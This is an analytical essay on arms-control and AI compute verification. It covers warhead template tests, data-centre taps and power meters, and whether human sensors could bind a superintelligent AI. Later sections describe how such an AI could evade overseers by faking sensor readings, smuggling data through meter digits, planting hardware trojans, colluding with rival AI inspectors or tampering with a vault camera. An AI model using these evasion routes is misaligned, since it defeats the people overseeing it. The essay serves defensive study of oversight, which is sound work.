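The last fake is a borderline case. Suppose an inspector rejects an item if a genuine one would have less than a 1 per cent chance of scoring as high. This fake would pass. Raising the limit to 5 per cent would catch it but would also reject one genuine warhead in 20. Counting four times as many bubbles would probably raise this fake's score to about 50, which a genuine item would almost never reach. The team tested only one angle and one neutron energy, and used no nuclear material, so the experiment supports the principle but gives little evidence of how well a state could disguise a fake warhead.

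Philippe and colleagues also worked out the host's best chance when there are n objects, including the reference. The host could present fakes for all the others, with matching preloads, plus one correct preload for the reference. The trick works if the inspector happens to put the correct preload behind the reference, which has probability 1/n. Otherwise, the fakes still pass with some small probability β because of noise. The total is

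1/n + (1 − 1/n)β.

With ten objects and β = 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Three independent rounds would reduce it to 0.007.

### What the warhead protocol still trusts

The protocol shows only that the items match the reference, so it is useless if the reference is a fake. Philippe and colleagues suggest letting the inspector pick the reference from missiles or bombers in active service, since a state is unlikely to arm its deterrent with dummies. The parties then have to keep the reference under watch until it reaches the test room.

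The inspector also has to trust the detectors. The inspector takes some home for independent calibration, and can have others cleared by pressure and tested again after the measurement. Room temperature matters too, because it affects how much energy a neutron needs to make a bubble. Philippe and colleagues kept their detectors at about 21 °C and monitored the temperature. A host who controlled the heating might be able to shift the counts without touching a detector, and the inspector would need a trustworthy thermometer to notice.

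Each side measures the neutron source's output with its own instrument to confirm that the source delivered the agreed dose. The host has to trust that the inspector only counts bubbles, because measuring how radioactive the detectors had become might reveal something about the preloads. The inspector therefore works in full view.

The protocol also assumes that no fake looks like the real warhead from every angle and at every neutron energy the inspector might choose. A fake can have the wrong materials or the wrong shape. The later neutron-resonance experiment focused on materials, using neutrons whose absorption depends on the isotope. According to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, researchers have not settled on an optimal protocol despite decades of work.

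### Measuring AI data centres from outside the chips

The server hall has no equivalent of the reference warhead, because its agreement limits a quantity and does not require the hall to match another hall. A treaty on AI would probably have the same difficulty. It would govern what thousands of chips compute, while their owners would want to protect their models, code and customers' data. The chips could sign reports about their own work, but attacks on remote attestation since 2025 show that an owner with physical access can undermine such reports. Several designs therefore add separate equipment that measures the chips from outside.

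In their RAND paper, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each is meant to be enough to verify compliance by itself if fully implemented.

| Layer | What the verifier relies on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Signed reports from the AI chips | Flaws in the hardware may be impossible to repair |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
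| Analogue sensors | Power draw, temperature and similar readings | Estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Other parties cannot easily check the evidence |

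A network tap copies the data passing along a cable, and the verifier compares a sample of it with the traffic the declared work should have produced. Some links between AI chips are so closely integrated with the chips that tapping them would require redesigning the hardware. Taps between servers or racks are easier to add but capture less. The traffic also has to be unencrypted, unless the owner shares the key.

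With analogue sensors, the verifier tries to account for all the computing the chips could have done. If a declared job on 1,000 chips should take 20 days but takes 25, up to a fifth of the chips' time may have gone to something else, and the power readings should show whether the chips were idle in that time. If the verifier can estimate the work only to within 10 per cent, the owner of 100,000 chips can hide the work of 10,000. Baker and colleagues think that keeping the error small might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

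The proposed precautions for these devices are much the same as in nuclear inspections. Both sides would agree on simple, open designs. The owner would scan the devices, take apart a random sample and physically limit what they can transmit, while the verifier would rely on its own suppliers and on tamper-evident casings.

Counting chips is a more direct measurement. The verifier would follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction and check that they are where the owner says. Cankaya's formula for random sampling shows why this is affordable. If a fraction p of the chips on the list are missing, n random checks find at least one with probability

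1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the listed chips are missing, a verifier who checks 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If 0.1 per cent are missing, the same chance takes 3,000 checks. These numbers hardly depend on the total number of chips. But because the sample is drawn from a list, it cannot include chips that were left off the list.

Inspectors can look for hidden equipment rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency already checks nuclear plants against their declared designs, including during construction, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. An inspector who saw the server hall's trenches before the builders filled them in would have a good chance of noticing a bypass cable.

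Employees may know about violations that no instrument detects. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet verifiers regularly, so that they can point out false declarations. Published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 100 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the verifier would hear about it 63 per cent of the time. A state could reduce this chance considerably by using ten carefully chosen people and watching them. Violators may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work.

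### The Oxford design

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes two possible ways to check computations without revealing their contents. In the first, security features already built into AI chips produce cryptographic commitments to the code and data in use. In the second, new hardware in the network commits to all the traffic.

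On either route, the owner later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that the parties built and guard together. Software there checks the data against the commitments and tests whether the computation followed the rules. The parties receive only the results. Harack and colleagues assume that both sides inspect all the hardware involved and monitor it continuously.

They prefer to put new verification functions in separate devices, because nobody can check the whole structure of a cutting-edge chip without destroying it. Simpler devices could be made in older factories under joint supervision, perhaps after only several months of focused work. They conclude that rules on computing in data centres cannot be verified today but could be within a few years with serious effort. This judgement is about engineering nobody has yet done, and they acknowledge that the difficulty and cost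 of the network route at scale are unknown.

### The MIRI design

Cankaya's design, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, assumes less trust. The owner and the verifier are hostile states with the best hackers in the world, and neither trusts any chip that the other has made. The tap works like this:

1. The verifier's tap hashes the data entering and leaving a group of AI servers, and sends out only the hashes.
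2. An optical splitter, which is little more than two strands of glass fused together, gives the owner a copy of everything the tap sends. The owner computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and checks that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The owner's equipment converts the light signal to electricity and back. This removes any message hidden in the colour or timing of the light. Another splitter sends the result back to the verifier's device, which checks that the owner has not changed the hashes.
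4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner must feed the original data into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
5. At least three computers in the room, supplied by the owner, the verifier and a third party, repeat the computation and check it against the rules. A result leaves the room only if they agree.

The parties therefore need to agree only that parts like the splitters, which they can inspect under a microscope, are sound. A tap that sends false hashes to help the owner would also have to pass the later checks.

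This cross-checking works because both sides start from exactly the same bits, so it would not transfer easily to the server hall's power meter. If each party clamps its own meter to the cable, one might read 901.3 kilowatts and the other 901.6. The operator can check only that the two readings are close, so the last digits of the verifier's readings could carry a hidden message. If readings to a tenth of a kilowatt may differ by up to 1 kilowatt, the verifier's meter could report any of about 20 acceptable values each minute. Over a month, this is enough to smuggle out about 23 kilobytes, which could include passwords or cryptographic keys. Rounding the readings to the nearest 10 kilowatts would remove most of this capacity. Cankaya's taps leave out timestamps for the same reason.

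The design relies mainly on guards. The parties continuously monitor who enters the data centre, what equipment they touch, the tap cables and the perimeter. Inspectors also check random samples of the simpler parts. Seals, unclonable functions and hardware keys are extra layers that the design never depends on alone, which makes sense given that one team defeated every seal it studied. Cankaya thinks fully tamper-proof hardware is unlikely in the near future, if ever, when the verifier does not know what the adversary can do.

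The owner might also try to send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers holding such leaks below kilobits per second far more achievable than stopping them completely. At 1 kilobit per second, sending out a trillion-byte AI model would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry nearly two million words of plain text a day, so the limit protects much better against secretly exporting a model than against secretly using one.

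Optionally, the verifier can also ask a server for data at random positions in its memory and time the answers. Reading from local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another machine takes 1,000 or 2,000. If the verifier first fills the memory with random data, correct and prompt answers show that the memory has no room left for a hidden program. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's over a network.

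The three designs differ most in where the verifier examines private data and how much it relies on the AI chips:

| | RAND | Oxford | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where private data are examined | On the AI chips, or on trusted computers on or off the site | In a neutral data centre | In a sealed room on the owner's site |
| Reliance on the owner's AI chips | In one of six layers | In one of two routes | None |
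| Undeclared data centres | Chip tracking, staff and intelligence | Mainly satellite images and intelligence | Outside the design |

If the inspection equipment is in a neutral data centre, the parties have one place to guard, but secrets must be sent there. If each site has its own room for the equipment, secrets don't leave the owner's premises, even in encrypted form, but the parties must guard many rooms. Cankaya leaves this choice open for negotiators.

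### Hardware kept off the books

Cankaya posted the draft on the forum LessWrong, under the title *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, to invite criticism. One commenter objected that the design fails if a government can build data centres that the verifier does not know about. Cankaya agreed that this is an important problem, and said that it comes before the design and is more political than technical.

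The objection is serious, because an undeclared data centre has no taps, meters or guards. A country could use one to avoid inspection, just as a single site could use a bypass cable to avoid a tap. Smugglers already move AI chips in large numbers. Baker and colleagues note that a violator will choose whichever route is least likely to be discovered, so excellent measurements at declared sites do little good if hidden sites are easy to run.

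The best available response is to start tracking chips at the factory. This would miss chips already sold, although Baker and colleagues think verifiers could trace many of them retroactively. For the rest, the verifier has to rely on intelligence, satellite images and whistleblowers. A small hidden site may not matter at first, but it will matter more as AI systems need less computing to reach a given ability. Neither RAND nor Oxford offers an instrument that would find such a site, and it seems unlikely that one exists.

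### The burden on honest users and false alarms

To recheck a computation exactly, the verifier has to get identical results, but computers round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. With common 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Another commenter argued that every program and library in a data centre would have to be frozen or constantly rechecked. This would burden honest owners as much as cheats and give both an incentive to move their work to unmonitored machines.

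Cankaya replied that several common programs already give identical results when they run a finished model under fixed conditions, and that the verifier mainly needs to know the order of the additions. The commenter conceded this but said that training a model is much harder to recheck. Cankaya also treats training as a separate problem and suggests auditing finished models until training can be verified. So the burden may be acceptable for running models, but nobody has shown that it would be for training. Cankaya's design target is for the added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

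False alarms could be a bigger problem. If the verifier checks 10,000 samples a day and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the honest ones, it has ten false alarms to investigate every day, and a cheat who triggers another alarm can blame a malfunction. Commenters expected the AI programs that would screen the samples to make many such mistakes. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the usual error rate in advance and agree on steps for investigating anomalies, but the draft does not specify those steps.

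The design also relies on deterrence, since a state that wants its cheating to stay secret has to avoid being caught even once. One commenter pointed out that this reasoning covers only human adversaries. An AI system trying to deceive the verifier might not care what happened after it was caught.

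## Whether human sensors could bind a superintelligent prover

Suppose an AI system far more capable than its human overseers runs the server hall, instead of a company or state with human engineers and suppliers. The overseers have capped its power use at 1 megawatt to limit its computing, and it claims to comply. Their sensors bind the AI, as prover, if it has only a small chance of breaking the cap and still convincing the verifier that it has not.

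### The pessimistic argument

The argument that no human sensors could do this has four premises:

1. People learn about the world only through finite physical channels, such as wires, lenses and eyes.
2. A prover that can act on a device, its surroundings or its supply chain can produce the reading that compliance would give.
3. Doing so is worth the cost to the prover.
4. People cannot detect it in time.

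If all four premises are true, the prover can exceed the cap and the verifier will accept its claim. The argument about the two halls applies here too, with a prover skilled enough to make almost any cheating hall look compliant. To prevent this, the people need only one premise to be false, but it has to be false every time the prover might cheat.

Nobody seriously disputes that the channels are finite, but that establishes less than it seems to. People can know some mathematics without sensors, and even a superintelligence cannot prove a false theorem, but the hall's power draw has to be measured. At two bytes a minute, a month of readings comes to about 86 kilobytes. A prover could never match a compliant hall's readings by blind guessing, but it doesn't have to, because it knows roughly what such a hall would send. A wider channel therefore helps only if the verifier knows something about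 the right answer that the prover does not, or if the prover is physically unable to deliver that answer.

The claim that a superintelligent prover could produce false readings is ambiguous. The prover might be able to fool any single sensor without being able to fool every sensor at once. The conclusion that human sensors could not bind it requires the stronger claim, that it could fool them all at once.

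### What physics rules out

Some things are impossible for any prover, however intelligent.

| Physical limit | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing travels faster than light | Answering a surprise challenge from farther away than the timing allows | Leaving a small device near the verifier and moving the servers elsewhere |
| Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state | Reading a secretly prepared photon and sending on a perfect copy | Passing the photon on unread, or using entanglement |
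| Matter barely stops neutrinos | Hiding a nuclear reactor behind a shield | Using any other source of power |
| Energy is conserved | Making heat disappear | Releasing the heat where nobody measures it |

Distance bounding relies on the limit on signal speed, so it requires no estimate of the prover's abilities if the verifier assumes the prover takes no time to process signals. The verifier's clock must still be accurate and its random numbers unpredictable.

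Reactors emit vast numbers of neutrinos, particles that pass through the Earth almost undisturbed. No wall could block the neutrinos from a reactor secretly powering the hall, but nearly all of them would pass through the verifier's detector too, so a small reactor might still go unnoticed.

Energy conservation is the most relevant limit for the hall. Suppose the prover secretly draws an extra 0.5 megawatts for a year, about 1.6 × 10¹³ joules in total, and tries to keep the heat on site. Storing it in water that warms by 50 degrees would take about 75,000 tonnes, enough to fill 30 Olympic swimming pools. The heat therefore has to leave the site, and the verifier can monitor the routes it takes.

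The main reply is that the prover controls the sensor's surroundings. A sensor measures conditions at one spot, and physics seldom prevents those conditions from being misleading. The prover could run a second conductor through the meter's ring or chill the air beside a thermometer. Physical limits help most when the verifier controls everything between the quantity being measured and the sensor, for example by measuring heat from surrounding land that the prover cannot reach.

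The cap also limits electricity use rather than computing, which is what the overseers care about. A prover that designs more efficient chips could do much more computing within an accurately measured 1 megawatt.

### Secrets and machines older than the prover

A superintelligence is no better than anyone else at guessing a random number that somebody chose by tossing coins before the prover existed and has kept secret on paper since. The meter could use such secrets instead of digital signatures, which rely on unproven assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

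Let p be a prime number a little below 2⁶⁴. For each minute i, the meter and the verifier share two random numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, both smaller than p. The meter sends its reading vᵢ with the tag

tᵢ = aᵢvᵢ + bᵢ (mod p),

where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. A forger who wants to replace vᵢ with another reading v′ needs the tag tᵢ + aᵢ(v′ − vᵢ), and so has to know aᵢ. Since bᵢ is random, the original tag reveals nothing about aᵢ. The forger's chance of guessing right is 1/p, or about one in 18 billion billion, regardless of computing power. Each pair of numbers works only once, but a year's supply takes up just 8.4 megabytes.

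The prover can still extract the numbers from the meter, unless the meter erases them first. The supply of numbers also runs out eventually, and people then have to create and deliver new secrets with the prover already present. A sensor that the prover does not suspect exists is another kind of secret, with its own difficulties.

People could also use measuring equipment that is older than the prover. Kütt and Glaser's *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) describes an information barrier they built around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has only 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions. They argue that such a simple machine leaves little room for hidden functions, and that nobody would have planted a flaw in a 1970s processor to defeat an inspection device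 that had not yet been specified. Their prototype compares an item's gamma radiation with a stored reference. In tests with small radioactive sources instead of warheads, it took two to three minutes per measurement and clearly separated 150 measurements of a valid item from 150 of an invalid one.

The argument for vintage chips is stronger against an AI that did not exist when the factory made them. However, Kütt and Glaser had to add newly designed cards with a non-vintage commercial power supply and converter. Manufacturers also still produce the 6502, so a prover could try to pass off a new, altered chip as an old one. Kütt and Glaser suggest checking the age of the parts, or comparing X-ray images with the circuit, which enthusiasts have mapped transistor by transistor. Using old parts protects against rigging at the factory, but a magnet can fool an old sensor as easily as a new one.

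Old equipment also wears out. If people store 1,000 old meters and 5 per cent a year need repair, only about 360 will be untouched after 20 years. Each repair gives the prover a new chance to tamper with a meter. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists maintenance, along with design, manufacture and assembly, among the stages at which an attacker could hide a malicious circuit in a sensor. Recalibration has the same problem, because the technician compares the meter with another instrument that the prover may have tampered with. A stockpile of old spare parts and reference instruments would delay this problem, probably by decades for something as simple as a current transformer.

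### The price of a consistent lie

The more kinds of sensors people use, the harder cheating becomes. A hall that draws 1.4 megawatts warms its transformers, makes its cooling fans work harder and increases the load at the power company's substation. A cheater must make each false reading plausible and keep the readings consistent with each other from minute to minute. If a person caused the temperature jump at the Paris weather station, they failed to produce a believable humidity reading to go with it.

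A superintelligent prover would probably avoid that mistake, because it could simulate a compliant hall once and read off what every sensor should show. The hard part is substituting those readings for the real ones. If all the sensors send their data through one computer, the prover only has to take over that computer. If people read the instruments by hand, in places with different owners, the prover has to manipulate each reading separately.

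Suppose that interfering with one sensor carries a 20 per cent chance of detection. If the prover must attack ten sensors separately, its chance of going undetected is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If all ten share a computer, so that one attack is enough, the chance is 80 per cent.

Whether the lie is worth its cost also depends on what the prover wants. Let G be its gain from cheating undetected, L its loss if caught, C the cost of the deception and d the chance of detection. A prover that maximises its expected gain cheats if

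(1 − d)G > dL + C.

Suppose a prover that cheats has a probability d = 0.9 of being caught, loses L = 20 if caught, and uses C = 5 in resources to fool the sensors, with L and C in whatever units it cares about. If cheating undetected would gain it G = 100, it complies, because its expected gain of 0.1 × 100 = 10 is less than its expected loss of 0.9 × 20 + 5 = 23. If G is 1,000, its expected gain is 100 and it cheats. More sensors raise both d and C, but a prover with its own factories can lower C, and one that expects people to be unable to punish it faces an L close to zero. Many different kinds of sensors are therefore a good defence against a prover with modest aims, and a weaker one against a prover for which a single success would be decisive.

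### Inspections the prover cannot predict

One objection to the claim that people cannot detect cheating is that they could inspect at random. If the prover uses a bypass cable on one day in five and inspectors come on 12 random days a year, the chance of at least one visit on a cheating day is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93 per cent. The inspectors should roll physical dice to choose the days, since the prover might have compromised a computer's random number generator.

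But the prover may see the inspectors' car at the gate and need only a second to switch off the bypass. The inspectors should therefore look for things it cannot undo quickly, such as the cable itself, a recently filled trench or concrete that is still warm.

Detection also has to come soon enough. If people have a 5 per cent chance of discovering the bypass each day, a prover that needs it for 90 days has about a 1 per cent chance of finishing undetected, while one that needs it for a week has about a 70 per cent chance. Inspection is much more useful against slow violations than against quick, irreversible ones.

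The prover might also influence the inspectors. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, expect that advanced AI can manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and warn that giving small groups too much power makes them targets. Adding inspectors helps less than it seems, because an argument that persuades one may well persuade the others. The inspectors could refuse all contact with the prover, but it might still reach them through other people.

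### Provable contracts and tamper-sensing hardware

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, a computer scientist who has long worked on AI safety, propose taking many of these decisions away from people. They argue that mathematical proof is the best tool for controlling advanced AI, because finding a proof may take great intelligence but checking one does not. One proof checker they mention is only 300 lines long. People would write the safety requirements and the checker, and an untrusted AI could find the proofs.

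To extend this to the physical world, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks whether an action meets a formal specification before allowing it. Such a contract might stop a drone from taking off, or an AI chip from running a program, unless there is a valid proof of safety. The contracts would sit in tamper-sensing devices that measure things like temperature, radiation, acceleration and electric and magnetic fields. A device that detected an attack would warn the rest of the network and erase its cryptographic keys. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that such devices detect every physically possible attack. They also call for "provably valid sensors", which would check several sources against each other, using a formal theory of how reliable the combined information is.

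Their proposal would handle the bypass cable better than a meter does. It describes AI chips that run only while they receive a steady supply of cryptographic tokens. If every chip in the world worked like this, undeclared servers on a bypass cable could not run without tokens. The overseers would control what the chips could do, so they would not need to measure the hall's electricity.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than proof will work. Gödel's completeness theorem states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. So if a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find that way. Evidence short of proof is dangerous because an adversary can manufacture it.

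This reasoning is sound for a finite program. For a physical device, the theorem implies only that some world consistent with the axioms violates the property, and that world may not be the actual one. The converse problem is worse, since a proof covers only worlds that fit the axioms, and the actual device may not fit them, for instance because a worker soldered in an extra part. The proof therefore relies on the description of the device as a trusted input.

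Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so at best they guarantee something about an approximate model of the world. Engineers formally verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The verification showed that the program would not fail through certain internal bugs, but not that the computer's transistors would work or that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

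Dickson thinks the most worrying threats from AI are much harder to model than a landing, because they involve human bodies and minds. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single, unusually simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. Models also need data about their starting conditions. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help find proofs, but sees little evidence that it will soon solve the modelling and measurement problems. If only a superintelligence can solve them, he writes, the help will come too late.

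Dickson's last point applies most directly to sensors. Suppose the prover supplies a flawless proof that a meter design detects all tampering. The verifier still has to know that the meter on the wall matches that design, down to its transistors and wires, with no manufacturing defects or back doors. Dickson concludes that any proof about a physical machine would need to be accompanied by intensive, continuous physical inspection.

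Others share his doubts. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports AI tools that write formally verified software, but describes proofs about biology as far beyond current science.

A commenter on Dickson's essay found his criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's boldest claims somewhat reasonable, though uncharitable, but objected that he attacks a straw man by treating a related proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues as essentially the same. Dickson discusses proving that arbitrary DNA is harmless by simulating a whole human body for years, whereas the commenter quotes narrower examples from that proposal, such as a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. Similarly, in the hall, it might be feasible to prove that a particular casing erases a key when anyone drills into it, even though proving that the operator will do no harm is hopeless.

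Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, since they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He also argued that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience, so they provide a complete basis for modelling hardware. Others in the discussion disagreed about how much this helps. One side said physicists know how to derive the behaviour of everyday materials from the basic laws and how much accuracy each step loses. The other said engineers rely on measurements at every level, and nobody given only the basic laws could have predicted how water freezes under pressure.

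*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who fears that a safety proof might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". This is possible, but new physics has seldom affected equipment that works at everyday energies. Attacks that use familiar physics in ways the designers left out of their model are probably a bigger danger. In 2025, for example, people broke protected processors with ordinary electronics.

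Dickson argues persuasively that proofs cannot replace inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro's approach could still make inspection easier, because once a design is proved to resist a list of attacks, inspectors only have to check that the device matches the design and that the list is complete. Neither task is easy, and nobody has yet proved that any device detects every physically possible attack.

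Their plan also requires the contracts to be everywhere. In the discussion with Dickson's readers, Omohundro agreed that an AI hiding outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem. He hopes all AIs will eventually be under a single proven infrastructure, and thinks the period before that is the most dangerous.

### When the prover makes the sensors

People might want to buy sensors from the prover because its designs are better or cheaper. Suppose it delivers 1,000 power meters, of which it has rigged 20, and people dismantle 100 at random. The chance that they miss all 20 is

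C(980,100)/C(1000,100) ≈ 0.12,

where C(n,k) counts the ways of choosing k items out of n. Dismantling 200 would reduce this to about 1 per cent.

The prover does better by rigging fewer meters. If it rigs only one, the inspectors miss it 90 per cent of the time. They can counter this by also choosing at random which of the 900 remaining meters to install on the main cable. If the prover rigged r meters, it succeeds only if the inspectors miss all r and then happen to install one of them, which has probability

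C(1000 − r,100)/C(1000,100) × r/900.

The prover's chance of success is about 0.26 per cent if it rigs 20 meters, and below 0.4 per cent even if it rigs nine or ten, the best choice. The chance is lower still if the verifier installs three meters on the main cable and the prover must corrupt all of them.

These figures hold only if anyone who dismantles a rigged meter recognises the fault. If inspectors recognise it only half the time, the chance of missing all 20 rises from 12 per cent to about 36 per cent. If they never recognise it, the check cannot detect any rigged meters.

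A hardware trojan is a hidden, malicious change to a circuit that usually does nothing until triggered. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) tested whether inspectors can find such changes by photographing the inside of chips with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. They examined four chips with progressively smaller features. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the team missed some of the changes on the chip with the smallest features.

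Better microscopes would not fully solve this problem. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images and found that all four chips contain pairs of cells, the standard building blocks of chips, that do different things but look the same. Most pairs are logical opposites, such as a cell that outputs 1 when two bits differ and one that outputs 1 when they match. The team then took an open-source processor and used these pairs to design a back door that this kind of inspection would not reveal.

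Dorschel and colleagues' method detected every change that Puschner's team had made, because those changes did not use the lookalike pairs. Designers can avoid such pairs with little overhead, and more expensive imaging could tell some of them apart. But these remedies assume an attacker who only swaps one standard cell for another. Dorschel and colleagues write that "no practical defenses are feasible" against a manufacturer who can change anything. A superintelligent prover with its own chip factory would be such a manufacturer.

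Sensors can contain trojans outside their digital chips. Wang and colleagues hid them in the analogue parts of 14 sensors, including temperature, light and pressure sensors. Until activated, the altered sensors gave readings at least 97 per cent similar to those of normal ones. An outside physical signal could then make them give false values, with an average success rate above 95 per cent. One alteration added no components, so counting the parts would not reveal it. Most of the altered sensors were prototypes on circuit boards, and a careful inspector might well have noticed the trojans, but a superintelligent prover could presumably hide them better.

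The verifier can respond by accepting only sensors that people fully understand. An inspector can unwind the wire of a current transformer, and the tubes of gel in the warhead test are just as simple. If people can make such a sensor themselves from an old design, they don't need to buy it from the prover. This approach would become difficult if some new danger could be detected only by equipment that people cannot understand.

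### Rival AIs as inspectors

Another AI system might recognise faults that people cannot. The overseers could have one AI build the meters and reward a rival for each fault it finds. Like a proof, a fault can be hard to find but easy to check. If the rival reports that a certain signal makes a meter read low, people can send the signal and see whether it does. The test also protects the builder from false accusations, unless the rival has tampered with the meter.

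The main danger is collusion. The builder and the inspector may have similar goals, especially if they are copies of one model or had similar training, and both might prefer people to have weaker control. An inspector that expects to gain more from the builder's success than from the reward has reason to keep quiet. Adding inspectors does not necessarily help. If there is a 20 per cent chance that all of them are colluding with the builder, the chance of a miss is at least 20 per cent.

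Overseers can test whether an inspector is hiding the builder's faults by secretly planting faults of their own among the meters. To look honest, a colluding inspector must report the planted faults while concealing the builder's, so it has to tell them apart. The test fails if the inspector can learn from the builder which faults to hide, or if the planted faults are noticeably cruder. Separating the AIs would make coordination harder, but the builder could still hide a message in the pattern of its faults. Rival inspectors are therefore useful mainly to supplement sensors that people can check without them.

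### Three situations for the prover

Human sensors have the best chance of binding a superintelligent prover if they were in place before it and it is confined. Suppose people installed the hall's meters, sealed the supply cables and guarded the surrounding land before switching the AI on, and the AI can affect the outside world only through the answers it sends. It then has little ability to falsify a reading, because it cannot reach the devices, their surroundings or their suppliers. Sensors could probably hold it to a simple power limit, such as 1 megawatt. This would last only as long as people kept maintenance away from it and its answers did not persuade them to relax the guard.

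A prover with its own industry is in a much stronger position. It can dig, build power plants and make chips that need no tokens, so it can do the computing that matters elsewhere without fooling the meters in the declared hall. It still cannot destroy heat or exceed the speed of light, but people would have to search the whole planet for the heat, and some of their satellites and cameras might depend on the prover's products. Sensors could hinder it and catch some mistakes, but it is hard to see how they could bind it.

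If the prover makes the sensors but has no other access to the site, security depends on whether people can recognise a rigged sensor. With a simple current transformer, dismantling some units at random and installing others at random can keep the prover's chance of cheating successfully below 1 per cent. With a complex chip, the same procedure may give no protection, and the verifier would be safer with a cruder meter that people had built themselves.

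## The vault thought experiment and asking an AI about tampering

To deceive its overseers, the AI that runs the server hall has to predict what the meters will show. It can only predict that they will read 0.9 megawatts while the hall draws 1.4 if its calculations account for the bypass cable. So if the AI could fool any sensor people can build, they might try to find out from the AI itself whether the meters have been bypassed.

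Much of the discussion of this idea starts from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its internal calculations but does not put in its output.

### A diamond that people see only on camera

An AI runs a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with a large number of sensors and machines. The owners can't operate the machines themselves, and they see the diamond only through a camera. The AI chooses its actions like this:

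1. Prediction. A trained model, the predictor, takes the camera's recent pictures and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would show next.
2. Judgement. People watch predicted videos and say whether they like the outcome, and another model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. Search. The system tries many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video gets a high rating.

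Some sequences stop the robber. Others let the robber leave with the diamond but put a fake on the pedestal, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The predicted videos look equally good, so the search doesn't favor the sequences that stop the robber. This can happen even if the AI bears no one ill will. Suppose the search finds 50 sequences that keep the diamond and 150 that lose it while the video still shows one. If it picks one of the 200 at random, the owners lose the diamond 75 per cent of the time.

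The vault's owners are worse off than the verifier of the two halls. The verifier might never meet a cheating hall that looks compliant, but the vault's AI searches huge numbers of plans and keeps whichever look good.

### Why more sensors do not settle the worst case

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, including cameras that watch each other, but they don't want to rely on them. Extra sensors may fail against an AI that carries out sophisticated enough plans, and if they do work, that only shows they work against the AIs people have tried so far. The centre wants training methods that would work even in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues also think it would be dangerous and unstable to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI, which would still be searching for plans that fool the sensors.

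The strength of the first reason depends on how much certainty one wants. Few safety measures work in the worst case, and someone verifying an ordinary hall would accept a meter that costs too much to fool. The second reason is stronger because it applies even while attempts to fool the sensors are failing.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses hardened sensors in more detail. Other AI systems could help design them and find their weaknesses. People would only have to decide whether a recorded set of actions and readings might involve tampering, rather than detect every robbery, and they could reject anything odd that the AI could have avoided. It is hard to imagine a human rebellion today that succeeded and left no trace.

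Sensor readings end up as files in data centres, so an AI that had already seized control could rewrite them all. Hardening the sensors can also hide the problem. If people improve them each time they catch the AI tampering, they may end up with a system that behaves well for years and then finds a plan that beats every sensor at once.

### A secret inside the diamond

A commenter on that post proposed putting a security tag inside the diamond. The tag holds a cryptographic secret and draws its power from light. A laser pointed into the room keeps sending it challenges, and a high-speed camera records its answers, which are zero-knowledge proofs that it knows the secret. To fake the picture, the AI would have to extract the secret, or reroute the signals to and from the tag, in the time between two frames. The commenter thought such tampering could be made extremely hard, though not physically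 impossible, and was unsure whether the idea would extend to anything much broader than a diamond in a vault.

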